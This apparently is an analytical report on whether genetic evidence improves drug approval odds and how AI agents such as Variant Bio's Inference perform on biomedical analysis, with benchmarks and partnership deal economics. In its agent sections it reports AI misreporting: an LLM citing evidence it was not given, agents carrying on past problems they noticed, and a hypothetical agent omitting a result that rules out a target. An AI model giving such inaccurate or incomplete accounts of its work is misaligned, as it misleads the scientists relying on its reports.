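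King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, repeated the analysis by Nelson's team at the drug company AbbVie, with about five more years of data. Support from OMIM improved the odds of approval at least as much as Nelson's team had reported. OMIM is a hand-curated catalogue of Mendelian diseases, which variants in a single gene can cause. Support from GWAS had a positive effect in the full data, but in the parts that Nelson's team hadn't used, the estimates were compatible with no effect, and one was negative.

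The best-known figure comes from *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024). The study used 29,476 drug pairs and 81,939 gene–trait pairs, and raised the similarity cut-off to 0.8. About 7% of the drug pairs had genetic support, and these were 2.6 times as likely as the rest to get from the first human trial to launch. Nelson and Painter worked on both this study and the 2015 one, so the 2024 result updates the earlier work and isn't an independent check.

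### What a ratio of 2.6 means

Minikel's team call this ratio relative success:

relative success = (supported pairs that succeeded ÷ all supported pairs) ÷ (unsupported pairs that succeeded ÷ all unsupported pairs)

If 10% of programmes without genetic support get from a first human trial to approval, the rate for programmes with it is 2.6 × 10% = 26%, so about three in four still fail. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.6 ratio is 2.3 to 3.0, which gives a success rate of 23% to 30%.

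This can still matter a great deal to a company. It would expect one approval from ten programmes without genetic support, and 2.6 from ten with it. If the programmes succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting no approvals would fall from 35% to 5%.

Some researchers instead report odds ratios, which look larger for the same result. In the example, the odds of success are 26 to 74 with support and 10 to 90 without, so the odds ratio is 3.2, while the relative success is 2.6.

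The ratio also describes targets more than individual drugs. A target-disease pair counts as a success if any drug against the target reaches the market for the disease. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. So if companies make more attempts at genetically supported targets, the extra attempts could explain some of the advantage.

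### Where the advantage appears

Genetic support barely helps in phase 1, where the ratio is 1.08. The ratio is 1.57 from phase 2 to phase 3, and 1.28 from phase 3 to approval. (These multiply to about 2.2, not 2.6, because the overall figure leaves out programmes still in progress, while the separate figures count them at each step they have passed.) It makes sense that genetic support helps most in phase 2, since that is usually the first real test of whether a drug works. The AI-enabled programmes in IQVIA's analysis showed roughly the opposite pattern.

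More evidence comes from trials that ended early. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, trained a language model to sort the reasons researchers gave for stopping 28,561 trials. The most common reason was too few patients (37%). Only 7.6% of the trials stopped because of a negative result, such as lack of efficacy, and 3.4% stopped for safety reasons.

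Trials that stopped for a negative result were less likely to have genetic support, with an odds ratio of 0.61. Trials that stopped because of COVID-19 showed no such difference, which is a useful check because the pandemic had nothing to do with the quality of the drug targets.

Trials that stopped for lack of patients also had less genetic support, which Razuvayevskaya and colleagues hadn't expected. They suspect that some sponsors had lost confidence in the drug but gave a more neutral reason for stopping. The study leaves out trials that ran to completion and then failed.

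### How far the figure depends on the data

Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, rebuilt the analysis with their own software and a different disease vocabulary. Using the same drug data as Minikel and colleagues, they got a relative success of 2.63. When they used other drug data, they got 2.92 from a carefully curated public database of drug trials, but only 1.60 from a large table they had combined from several public sources. Changing the genetic evidence made much less difference.

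Part of the drop occurred because the broader lists of diseases raised the share of pairs that counted as approved from 14% to 36%, which limits how high the ratio can go. If 36% of unsupported pairs succeed, a ratio of 2.6 would require 94% of supported pairs to succeed. But the odds ratio, which doesn't have this limit, also fell, from 2.53 to 2.25. A ratio of two to three seems to hold when the trial data are well curated, but a more precise figure doesn't mean much.

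Even the curated data have problems. The Codon's *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?*, a 2026 newsletter article, reports that the published tables count *HMGCR*, the target of statins, as a success three times, for three closely related cholesterol and blood-fat disorders. The pairing of the drug target PCSK9 with acute coronary syndrome counts as unsupported because the closest genetic trait, reduced blood flow to the heart, scores only 0.73 for similarity, while sepsis and inflammation score 0.80 and count as a match.

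As a reader pointed out in the comments under the article, random mismatches like the last two should make supported and unsupported pairs look more alike, and so pull the ratio towards 1. But duplicates give extra weight to a few famous successes and make the result look more certain than it is.

### Stronger and weaker kinds of support

The type of genetic evidence makes a large difference. Open Targets, the consortium behind the free target database, published a newer analysis of 100,526 GWAS. The paper, *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues, 2026), puts the relative success for GWAS evidence at 2.76. The table compares this with figures from the other studies. ClinVar is a public database of variants found in patients, and the GWAS Catalog collects published GWAS results.

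| Evidence linking the target to the disease | Relative success | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 2.6 | Minikel and colleagues |
| Mendelian disease (OMIM) | 3.7 | Minikel and colleagues |
| Mutations in tumours, for cancer drugs | 2.3 | Minikel and colleagues |
| Disease-causing variants in ClinVar | 4.4 | Kostiuk and colleagues |
| GWAS Catalog | 1.9 | Kostiuk and colleagues |
| GWAS, with a newer method for choosing the gene | 2.8 | Tsepilov and colleagues |

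Mendelian evidence probably does best because it leaves less doubt about the causal gene. Within GWAS, relative success rose with confidence in the gene. Tsepilov and colleagues found an odds ratio of 6.0 when the variant changes a protein, compared with 3.1 when it doesn't. These results are encouraging for Variant Bio's search for variants that disable a gene, such as the one in *ANGPTL8* in French Polynesia, but less so for the many loci where the company has to work out the gene indirectly.

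*Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* compares ways of doing that. It covers 992 drug pairs in which the target lay near a GWAS signal for the disease, and tests which methods picked out the targets of launched drugs:

- Choosing the gene nearest to the strongest variant gave an odds ratio of 3.76.
- Open Targets' locus-to-gene score, a machine-learning model that combines distance with other evidence, gave 3.40.
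- Colocalisation with gene activity gave 0.90, which is no better than chance. When colocalisation pointed to a gene other than the nearest one, only one of 34 targets had a launched drug.

This is awkward for Variant Bio, which presents colocalisation on an older product page as its way of identifying causal genes. Limiting the test to tissues relevant to the disease didn't help. One likely reason is that natural selection removes variants with large effects on the activity of important genes, so studies of gene activity tend to miss the genes that matter most.

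The confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 1.53, so a modest benefit is possible. The test used only gene activity, while Variant Bio also measures proteins and metabolites. Past drug developers may also have favoured the nearest gene, which would make that method look better than it is, although the researchers adjusted for each target's popularity. Still, an evaluation of Inference should test whether its agents do better than choosing the nearest gene.

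The advantage also varies by disease. In Minikel and colleagues' analysis, relative success was above 2 in 11 of 17 disease areas, and above 3 in four of those: blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases. There was no clear advantage for skin, eye or musculoskeletal diseases. The team suspects that genetics helps more with drugs that change the course of a disease than with drugs that relieve symptoms, since a painkiller can work without acting on the cause of the pain. They couldn't test this directly, but targets whose drugs are aimed at many unrelated diseases, such as the targets of painkillers and steroids, were less likely to have genetic support.

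### Direction and side effects

The 2.6 figure does not account for the direction of effect, so a pair counts as supported even if the genetic evidence suggests that the drug would do harm. Such drugs should mostly fail, so the ratio for drugs that act in the right direction may be higher.

Chen, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic evidence informs the direction of therapeutic modulation in drug development*, tested how well genetics predicts whether a drug should block its target. They trained a model on 47,822 gene-disease pairs with a known drug. When a pair whose drug blocks the target was compared with one whose drug doesn't, the model gave the first a higher probability of needing a blocker 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the recommended cut-off, its predictions of a blocking drug were right 75% of the time. But 67% of all the pairs had a blocking drug, so always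 predicting one would have been right nearly as often.

The main difficulty was a lack of data, since only 541 of the pairs had strong genetic associations. The score rose to 0.71 for pairs with at least nine of the model's 31 kinds of genetic information. An agent might do reasonably well on a gene that many studies cover, but its advice on direction for a new gene with one or two signals is best treated as a hypothesis.

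Genetics can also give some warning of side effects. *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs* (Minikel and Nelson, 2025) compared the side effects on the labels of 567 drugs with genetic evidence about the drugs' targets. The odds of a side effect were twice as high if the target had genetic evidence for a similar trait. For example, variants in *SCN5A* affect heart rhythm, and irregular heartbeat is a listed side effect of topiramate, a migraine drug that acts on that gene's protein.

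Such warnings are more useful for some side effects than for others. Of 40 drugs whose targets had genetic links to a racing heart, 31 had it listed on their labels. About 28% of genetic warnings for cardiovascular side effects in general matched the label, and the share was lower for most other kinds of side effects. An agent that reported every possible warning would raise many false alarms. The study covers only approved drugs, so it leaves out side effects bad enough to stop a drug in trials.

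Genes linked to many diseases seem to be riskier targets. Tsepilov and colleagues found them more often among the targets of trials stopped for safety reasons. Targets with a protein-changing variant and links to between two and five disease areas had the highest relative success, at 4.8. But the team chose that combination using the same drugs it used to measure the success rate, so the figure is probably too high for future drugs.

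### When the genetic evidence came later

Most of the genetic support in these studies turned up after the drug programmes had begun. Few programmes started because of genetics, and most of those were for Mendelian diseases. In programmes that started that way, the first trial came an average of 13 years after the genetic discovery, and approval came an average of 21 years after the discovery.

Drugs with genetic support may appear to succeed more often because a successful drug draws attention to its target, and researchers then look harder for genetic links. To test this, King and colleagues used only the genetic evidence available in 2013 and checked which drugs advanced over the next five years. Mendelian evidence predicted progress, even after they removed targets that already had an approved drug for a similar disease. This is the best evidence that the advantage doesn't come only from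 research done after a drug succeeds, but it applies only to Mendelian evidence. GWAS evidence didn't predict progress in the same test.

GWAS should be less prone to the problem, because they test the whole genome without favouring known targets. *Human genetics as a model for target validation*, a review of diabetes genetics, makes this point about the 2015 study, in which GWAS evidence alone gave a ratio of 1.8. But hindsight can still bias how researchers assign a gene to each signal. Open Targets trained its locus-to-gene model partly on known drug targets, and Minikel and colleagues used that model to decide which drug targets had genetic support. This is somewhat circular, but the circularity can't explain the whole result, because assigning each signal to the nearest gene requires no training and predicted approval just as well.

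A harder problem for a new platform is that its agents may find targets with little evidence beyond genetics, whereas the drugs in these studies usually had other evidence too, such as the laboratory results that led developers to choose their targets. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* concludes that it remains unclear how much genetic evidence improves the odds of success when a programme starts from it. The review also notes that the early estimates predate better methods, so they may be too low.

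### New signals and untried genes

Variant Bio is looking for new targets, so it matters whether recent discoveries are as useful as old ones. Early GWAS found the strongest signals, and later GWAS have needed huge samples to find weaker ones. King and colleagues saw little benefit from GWAS evidence reported after 2013. Minikel and colleagues, with more data and a better method of choosing genes, found no significant decline in benefit by year of discovery, effect size or variant frequency. Tsepilov and colleagues also found a stable advantage. The two more recent studies are more convincing, partly because King's team kept the older gene-assignment method to make their results comparable.

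But all these ratios start with targets that had already reached human trials. A platform starts much earlier, with a list of genes. Minikel and colleagues counted how many genes linked to type 2 diabetes had become the target of a launched diabetes drug:

| Source of the link | Genes | Targets of launched drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendelian forms of diabetes | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| GWAS before 2020 | 217 | 1 | 0.46% |
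| GWAS since 2020 | 645 | 2 | 0.31% |

The GWAS shares are so low mainly because nobody has tried to make drugs against most of those genes. Across all diseases, only about 1% of genetically supported combinations of gene and disease have reached human trials. Some of the rest may be excellent targets, but others may involve the wrong gene, a protein that no drug can reach, or a protein that a drug would have to boost, which is usually harder than blocking it. The 26% figure is not the chance that a gene on an agent's list will lead to a drug.

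The evidence mostly omits failures before human trials, and the 2.6 figure excludes them by design. When Minikel and colleagues looked separately at the step from preclinical work to phase 1, they highlighted a small advantage (1.38) for metabolic diseases. Companies may also drop many laboratory projects without announcing them, so no database can count them all.

Well-studied diseases also have a large influence on these results. Relative success was higher in areas with more genetic discoveries, and especially high for early findings about cholesterol and heart disease. When Tsepilov and colleagues adjusted for disease area and study size, their odds ratio fell from 3.62 to 3.14, so most of the advantage remained. They also found that 30% of disease-linked genes first appeared in studies outside their mainly European group. This supports Variant Bio's interest in other populations, but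 many of those studies were large and mixed, unlike a cohort of 1,000 islanders.

### Applying the ratio to Inference

These studies compare targets with genetic support to targets without it. Variant Bio's competitors can also choose supported targets, using free data from Open Targets. The advantage therefore comes from genetic evidence in general. To add to it, Inference would need to find better targets than the free tools do, or find targets sooner.

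The agents could also lose some of the advantage through mistakes. Suppose half of their recommended targets were as good as the supported targets in the studies, and the other half were no better than unsupported ones. In the worked example, the success rate would be halfway between 26% and 10%, or 18%, and the ratio would fall from 2.6 to 1.8. But the ratio could rise above 2.6, because the published figure reflects errors made by older automated methods, and an agent might make fewer.

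None of the studies tested an AI agent, so they can't show which is more likely. The software from Kostiuk and colleagues could help, because it can measure how much a new source of targets adds to an existing one. Agents can call it through the Model Context Protocol. For example, Variant Bio could have its agents rank targets using only the genetic data available in 2015, then compare the rankings with the results of later trials. Because the underlying LLM might have been trained on those results, a test on trials that haven't yet reported results would be more convincing.

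## How AI agents perform when tested on biomedical analysis

Variant Bio hasn't published a test of Inference's agents, and no outside group appears to have run one. In its launch release, Variant Bio wrote that the agents "autonomously execute PhD-level analyses", but gave no score or comparison. The best available guide to their performance is how other agents do on similar work, though those agents use different tools and data.

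### Agents built for drug research

Scientists at Stanford University developed Biomni, an AI research assistant for general biomedical work. The news site BioWorld covered it in July 2026 in an article by Moran, *AI co-scientist performs biomedical research 'at expert level' in less time*. Baichoo, Sarkar and Wang (2026) note in *V2G* that Biomni's developers also evaluate it on finding causal genes at GWAS loci, which is close to what Inference's agents do. A drug company can't tell from an "expert level" result on a mixture of tasks how often Biomni picks the right gene, because an agent could match experts at planning a laboratory experiment and still do badly at finding causal genes.

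The Virtual Biotech is Stanford's team of AI agents for drug research, in which a "virtual Chief Scientific Officer" divides up each question and combines the answers. Its developers describe three uses in *Science*. In the largest, the agents analysed 55,984 clinical trials and linked a trial's progress and side effects to how specific the drug's target is to certain cell types. The link is plausible because a drug against a protein that many tissues make can harm all of them. But the number of trials doesn't measure how often the agents were right.

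The other two uses are case studies. In one, the agents proposed treating lung cancer with an antibody that carries a toxic drug to cells with the protein B7-H3 on their surface. Drug companies were already testing such antibodies in lung cancer, so this was closer to assessing a known idea than discovering a new one. In the other, the agents looked at why the drug vixarelimab had limited effect in ulcerative colitis, and suggested other molecules may carry the signal that the drug blocks. It's much easier to explain a disappointing trial afterwards than to predict one. Stanford describes the system's results as hypotheses that need further testing.

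*Medea* reports a more systematic evaluation of an agent that works mainly with data on gene activity. The agent checks its code before and after each run, and can decline to answer if the evidence is too weak. Its developers compared it with existing approaches on three tasks:

| Task | Analyses | Largest improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Finding drug targets in five diseases | 2,400 | 46% |
| Finding pairs of genes that cancer cells can't survive losing together | 2,385 | 22% |
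| Predicting which bladder cancer patients respond to immunotherapy | 894 | 24% |

These are the best results from many comparisons, so the typical improvement was smaller. A 46% relative improvement could also mean a rise from 20% to 29% correct, which would leave most answers wrong. The design is still encouraging, because an agent that declines to answer at a difficult locus is more useful than one that always names a gene.

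*TRIAGE*, a 2026 conference paper by Xing, describes a system that tries to refute proposed drug targets. One agent proposes a target, a second looks for evidence against it, and a third simulates what would happen if a drug changed it. Xing tested the system on the outcomes of past trials, but the abstract gives no scores.

The value of such a filter depends on how many good targets it rejects. Suppose ten of an agent's 100 proposed targets are good, and the filter rejects 60% of the bad targets and 20% of the good ones. That leaves 44 targets, eight of them good, so the share of good targets rises from 10% to 18%. A company that can afford to test only a few targets would benefit despite losing two good ones. But past trials are a weak test of the filter, because the underlying LLM's training data may have included reports of the failures.

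### The "world's first" claim

Researchers were building agents for biological data well before January 2026. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) described LLMs that split a biological problem into smaller tasks and call specialised tools to solve them. SpatialAgent, an autonomous agent for studying where in a tissue each gene is active, dates to 2025, according to the reference list of *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (2026). Biomni, whose developers released the first version of their paper in mid-2025, can look for causal genes at GWAS loci, so Inference wasn't the first agent to do that task.

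Variant Bio's claim to be first may still be true in a narrower form. Biomni is a general research agent, while Variant Bio connected its agents to its own human cohorts and sold the combination to drug companies as a way to find targets. None of the earlier systems described above had all of those features. But drug companies can build similar tools for their own use without announcing them, so outsiders can't verify the claim.

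Other companies offer related products. *AI agents in action*, an undated page on Elsevier's website, describes MutAgent, whose agents turn a raw genome into an annotated list of variants and search for evidence on them. BioWorld tagged the Biomni article with Biomni Lab, the company Phylo, Anthropic's Claude Science and Google DeepMind's Co-scientist, among others. These tools seem to cover science more broadly, but a drug company could connect a general-purpose agent to Open Targets' free genetic data. Variant Bio's private cohorts will therefore probably give it a longer-lasting advantage than launching first.

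### Choosing the causal gene at a locus

Baichoo, Sarkar and Wang ran the test closest to Inference's main task. Their pipeline, V2G ("variant to gene"), collects evidence on each gene at a locus and combines it into a score. It then gives the genes, ranked by score, to an LLM, GPT-5.2, which makes its own ranking. The team compared the LLM's top-ranked gene with the gene experts had already accepted as causal.

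The fairest comparison covers 135 loci where the pipeline had found the accepted gene and Open Targets' locus-to-gene score made a prediction:

| Method | Accepted gene ranked first |
|---|---|
| Nearest gene | 61.5% |
| V2G's evidence score | 71.1% |
| Open Targets' locus-to-gene score | 76.3% |
| LLM given the scored list | 79.3% |
| LLM given only the trait and the gene names | 86.4% |

With the scored list, the LLM corrected the evidence score at 11 loci and made it worse at none, so the improvement is probably real. It also clearly beat the nearest-gene rule. It was right at 12 loci where Open Targets was wrong, but the reverse was true at eight, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

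The LLM chose the accepted gene at only 48.6% of the 296 test loci. Its accuracy was limited partly by the pipeline's searches, which missed the accepted gene at 114 loci. The team added the missing gene to the bottom of each of those candidate lists so that they could still score the locus, but the LLM chose it only 6% of the time.

### Recall or discovery

The LLM did best when Baichoo and colleagues gave it only the trait and the gene names in random order, with no evidence. It picked the accepted gene at 59% of the loci where the pipeline had missed it. With no data to analyse, it must have relied on what it had learned in training.

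At one locus for LDL cholesterol, the LLM explained its ranking in a way that a scientist could easily think came from the data. The evidence score had put *TDRD15* first, mainly because it was closest to the variant. Colocalisation couldn't separate the four candidate genes, since each had a probability of about 99%. In all five runs the LLM correctly moved *APOB* to the top. It explained that the gene's protein is part of the structure of LDL particles, a textbook fact that the pipeline hadn't supplied. In one run it also cited a "lipid eQTL", although the team hadn't told it which tissues the gene had eQTLs in.

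The team then moved each gene's name onto another gene's evidence. The LLM picked whichever gene was now in the top-scored row about 79% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 28%. If it had relied on memory alone, it would have followed the names. So it mostly accepted the score it received, and used its memory in the few cases where it disagreed. Accepting a good score is sensible, but someone who already has the score doesn't need an agent to repeat it. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, changed the top gene only once in 1,480 decisions.

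The LLM in this test saw only one score and three yes-or-no flags for each gene, while Inference's agents can presumably request the full results. GPT-5.2 is also several generations old, and a newer model with richer data might reason from that data much better. Still, the test shows that a high score on well-known genes isn't evidence that an agent discovers anything from data.

Recall isn't always a fault, since a human geneticist would also rely on it to choose *APOB* for LDL cholesterol. But it's a problem for Variant Bio, which wants new targets, because an LLM tends to recall genes that competitors have also read about. Baichoo and colleagues looked for signs of new discoveries at 115 loci where the LLM's choice differed from the accepted gene. They checked whether changes in the chosen gene cause related problems in mice or in people with rare diseases. The LLM's choices had no more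 support of this kind than a random alternative at the same locus.

Gao and colleagues suggested in 2024 that LLMs alone may not produce new hypotheses, because novel ideas wouldn't be in their training data. That now looks too pessimistic as a general rule. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. But testing a new drug target requires laboratory work and eventually trials, whereas a mathematical proof can be checked step by step.

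### How a time-split test would work

A time-split test asks an agent about discoveries that came after its LLM's training data end. For drug targets, it could go like this:

1. Choose an LLM and find out when its training data end, for example December 2025.
2. Collect loci whose causal genes nobody knew at that date but which later experiments identified, such as by editing the variant in cells.
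3. Give the agent only data from before the cut-off. Block web searches and newer versions of databases, which could contain the answers.
4. Compare the agent's choices with the experimental results. Do the same for the nearest-gene rule and Open Targets' score.
5. Run the test again with only the trait and the gene names.

An agent that only recalls answers should do much worse on these loci than on well-known ones. The names-only run is still necessary because an LLM can make a good guess from general biology. For example, a gene whose protein moves salt through the kidney is a sensible guess for a kidney disease, even if no paper has linked the two. If an agent scored 75% with the data and 60% with names alone, the 15-point difference would be a fair estimate of how much the data improved its score.

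*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) applies part of this idea to an agent called ClinGeX. Its developers tested it on 223 clinical genetics cases that expert databases had released after the cut-off of the models behind the rival agents, which included Biomni. This is better than using old cases, but a database can release an entry in 2026 about a variant that researchers described in 2020. The cut-off was that of the rivals' models, so it doesn't by itself rule out that ClinGeX's own model, DeepSeek-V4, was trained on some of the answers. The cases also involve interpreting patients' variants rather than choosing drug targets.

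It may be hard to find enough loci, because few experiments each year establish which gene is causal. With 135 loci, Baichoo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the LLM's three-point lead over Open Targets was real. If an agent and the nearest-gene rule differed in correctness about as often as in their study, a test would need roughly 260 loci to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point lead.

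Variant Bio could partly get around this by testing its agents on unpublished loci that its own laboratory has since resolved. No public LLM should have been trained on text about those loci. For the results to count as independent evidence, the company would have to publish them or let an outside group run the test.

### Longer analyses

Picking a gene from a short list is only one step in the work Variant Bio describes. In research for OpenAI, *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) tested agents on longer analyses. Li and Ho wrote 129 problems, several of which involve fine-mapping, colocalisation or Mendelian randomisation. Each problem gives the agent messy data files and a question, without instructions on which method to use. The data are simulated, so Li and Ho know the correct answer.

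In one problem, the agent must calculate the chance that a couple will conceive a child with a genetic disease after one partner tests negative as a carrier. It has to discard readings that only look like a missing piece of DNA, work out how often the test misses carriers of African ancestry, and average over all potential partners, including those who haven't taken the test. A mistake in any of these steps makes the final answer wrong.

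Alexander Strudwick Young, a UCLA geneticist who reviewed some of the problems, wrote that they would challenge a graduate student who didn't have repeated feedback from an experienced supervisor, so the benchmark is a reasonable test of what "PhD-level" might mean. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had the highest score, 31.5%. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 16.0%. The standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7% and never solved 46% of the problems.

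Scores on GeneBench-Pro are rising quickly. GPT-5.2 scored 4.9%, and OpenAI later reported 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's table also listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3%, so part of the apparent jump from 28.7% did not come from the newer model. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and set a new high on another test that includes real biological data, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The best agents may therefore now score above 37.1% on GeneBench-Pro too.

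An agent with a low pass rate can still be useful if its mistakes are easy to spot. In OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), reviewers estimated that an expert would need 20 to 40 hours for a typical problem, which at $200 an hour costs $4,000 to $8,000. An agent costs a few dollars per problem. But if an expert needs most of those hours to check the agent's answer, the company saves little.

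The models often found a problem in the data and then carried on as if they hadn't. Li and Ho call this a gap "between noticing and acting". Stronger models did better mainly because they changed the analysis when they saw a warning sign, and less because they saw more signs. An agent with this weakness might report that *GATM* is linked to creatinine but not to cystatin C, and still recommend it as a kidney target.

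Tests on other kinds of biological data give a similar picture:

- Diks (2026), in *scBench-Long*, reports that the best agent passed 16 of 63 runs (25.4%) on long analyses of single-cell data.
- Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Surveillance*, gave agents 100 tasks with DNA and RNA data from disease surveillance. The best one solved about half. Agents often picked the right workflow but the wrong reference data, thresholds or filters.
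- *EpiBench* (2026) contains 106 shorter tasks on the chemical marks and packaging that control gene activity. Agents had trouble deciding which samples to compare, making measurements comparable and reporting suitable statistics.

Variant Bio may avoid some of these mistakes by harmonising its data in advance. Each analysis still requires other choices, such as how much DNA to include in a colocalisation test or which population's LD data to use.

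### How errors build up

An analysis of 200 independent steps, each 99% reliable, has about a 13% chance of being flawless (0.99²⁰⁰). If each step is 99.9% reliable, the chance is about 82%. To reach 95%, the agent would have to average no more than one error in about 3,900 steps.

Checks can help a great deal. If each step starts out 99% reliable, and a check finds and fixes some of the errors, the chances change as follows:

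| Errors the check fixes | Errors left per step | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 13% |
| Half | 0.5% | 37% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 82% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 98% |

Most of an agent's 200 calls may be simple look-ups, which a fixed program can perform almost perfectly, but the few decisions about method are much harder. GeneBench-Pro problems have three to 13 such decisions, with a median of six. If every problem had six independent decisions, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate of 37.1% would imply that it got about 85% of them right. Getting 95% right would double the pass rate to about 74%. Variant Bio would probably gain more from checking these decisions than from making its look-ups slightly more reliable.

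A good check uses information that the original step didn't. For example, the agent could first run its whole analysis on *PCSK9* and LDL cholesterol, where the answer is known. If it concludes that a drug should raise PCSK9, it has probably mixed up the alleles. For a kidney target, it could compare creatinine with cystatin C. Li and Ho found a gap between noticing a problem and acting on it, so the software should also stop the analysis when a check fails, rather than let the LLM mention the problem and continue.

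#### When reruns help

Another option is to run the analysis several times and take the most common answer. Suppose an agent is choosing between two genes and is right in 70% of runs. If the runs are independent, the majority of five runs will be right 84% of the time. But if the agent is right in only 40% of runs, the majority will be right 32% of the time, because voting favors the answer the agent gives more often.

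Runs of the same LLM on the same data aren't independent either. Baichoo and colleagues ran their LLM five times and took a vote. On the 135 main loci, the vote scored 79.3%, while individual runs scored between 77.8% and 80.7%, so voting barely helped. Across all 296 loci, the five runs agreed at 261, and at least 117 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Most of these errors were at loci where the pipeline had missed the accepted gene, which rerunning the LLM couldn't fix.

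Reruns are more informative if something changes between them, such as using a different LLM, hiding the gene names or using a second cohort. If the answer stays the same, it's less likely to depend on one model's memory or on an error in one dataset. It also helps to record which LLM version produced each answer. When Baichoo's team repeated their test four months later, the score fell to 75.6%, and they couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model.

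Agents may not do this checking unless the software requires it. Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove reviewed some of the GeneBench-Pro problems. He told OpenAI that most of the agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data and weren't cautious enough about them.

The error calculation also leaves out findings that an agent retrieves but doesn't report. An agent could make 200 correct calls, retrieve the cystatin C result that rules out *GATM*, and omit it from the summary. A scientist would find it only by reading the intermediate results.

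## Partnership deals and drug programmes as evidence

Variant Bio has announced partnerships with three drug companies since April 2024, and one of them, Boehringer Ingelheim, has since expanded its agreement. These deals could be informative, because a partner's scientists can examine data and results that outsiders never see. But drug companies also try many new sources of targets without knowing which will work, and they rarely publish how each one turned out.

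| Announced | Partner | Disease | Stated value | What the partner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2024 | Evotec | Fibrosis | Undisclosed | Research funding, and possibly milestone payments or royalties |
| 7 January 2025 | Novo Nordisk | Metabolic disease, including obesity | Up to $50 million, plus possible option and milestone payments | New targets with genetic evidence |
| 6 January 2026 | Boehringer Ingelheim | Kidney and cardiorenal disease | Potentially over $120 million | New targets, under a licence agreement |
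| 23 September 2026 | Boehringer Ingelheim (extension) | Cardiovascular disease | No figure reported | Target discovery in a further disease area |

Variant Bio is the customer in its deal with Evotec, a German company that does much of its drug discovery for other firms. Evotec agreed to look for small molecules that act on a pathway involved in fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in organs such as the liver and lungs. Variant Bio had picked the pathway on genetic evidence. According to Evotec (2024), it receives research funding and may earn milestone payments or royalties if the programme succeeds. Evotec's scientists presumably thought the target had a reasonable chance, since part of their company's pay depends on the programme's success. The strength of this evidence depends on how much Evotec earns regardless of the outcome, which neither company has disclosed. The agreement also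 lets the partners check some unrelated kidney targets against Evotec's database of molecular data from patients.

Novo Nordisk, which makes the obesity drug Wegovy, pays Variant Bio to look for drug targets. It was the first large drug company to do so publicly, according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Nordisk and Variant set out to find new metabolic treatments*. Variant Bio (2025) announced that it would receive up to $50 million in upfront payment and near-term research funding, plus option and milestone payments. That is a large sum for a company that has raised $130 million from investors in total, though some of it probably pays for new studies. Bei Zhang, who leads drug discovery at Novo Nordisk, praised Variant Bio's ability to study metabolic disease "in places that have not yet been fully studied".

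The Boehringer deal covers kidney disease and cardiorenal disease, in which heart and kidney problems occur together. The announcement, reproduced in Pharma Industrial India's *Variant Bio partners with Boehringer Ingelheim for Research on Kidney Disease* (2026), lists an upfront payment and "potential licence and milestone payments totaling over USD 120 million". The wording doesn't make clear whether the total includes the upfront payment, though Fierce Biotech included it. When Variant Bio announced the extension to cardiovascular disease in September, the headline and opening line gave no value, and no outlet appears to have reported one.

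The Evotec and Novo Nordisk deals predate the agents. Variant Bio announced the kidney deal with Boehringer on the day it launched the agents, so it must have negotiated the deal earlier. Boehringer may have seen the agents at work by then, but in the announcement Variant Bio credits LLMs, machine learning and statistical genetics and doesn't mention agents. Only the September extension clearly came after the launch.

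### Upfront, licence and milestone payments

An upfront payment is due when the companies sign, and the recipient normally keeps it whatever happens later. Research funding pays for agreed work, often over several years. An option payment secures the right to take over a target, and a licence payment buys the rights to develop drugs against it. Milestone payments are due only if a project reaches agreed stages, such as choosing a drug candidate or starting a trial. Some contracts add royalties, a share of sales.

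Milestone payments can come long before a drug reaches patients. In April 2026, for example, Boehringer chose a first compound for further chemical work in its partnership with Cue Biopharma, which triggered a payment of $7.5 million, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Boehringer Ingelheim Pharma GmbH & Co. KG'*. The largest payments usually depend on late-stage trials and approval, which most projects never reach.

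The following table shows an invented deal with an announced value of $120 million. The chances after the first human trial are based on the FDA's rough figures for each phase, and the earlier chances are guesses.

| Payment | Amount | Chance of receiving it | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront | $10 million | 100% | $10.0 million |
| Licence for a target | $10 million | 50% | $5.0 million |
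| First human trial | $10 million | 20% | $2.0 million |
| Start of phase 3 | $20 million | 4.6% | $0.9 million |
| Approval | $70 million | 1.3% | $0.9 million |
| Total | $120 million | | $18.8 million |

The expected income is less than a sixth of the announced value, and more than half of that income is the upfront payment. Better targets would add little. If the chance of approval were multiplied by 2.6, the published advantage for drugs with genetic support, the expected income would rise by about $1.5 million. The real Boehringer contract may be quite different, but the same reasoning applies to any deal whose value lies mainly in late milestones.

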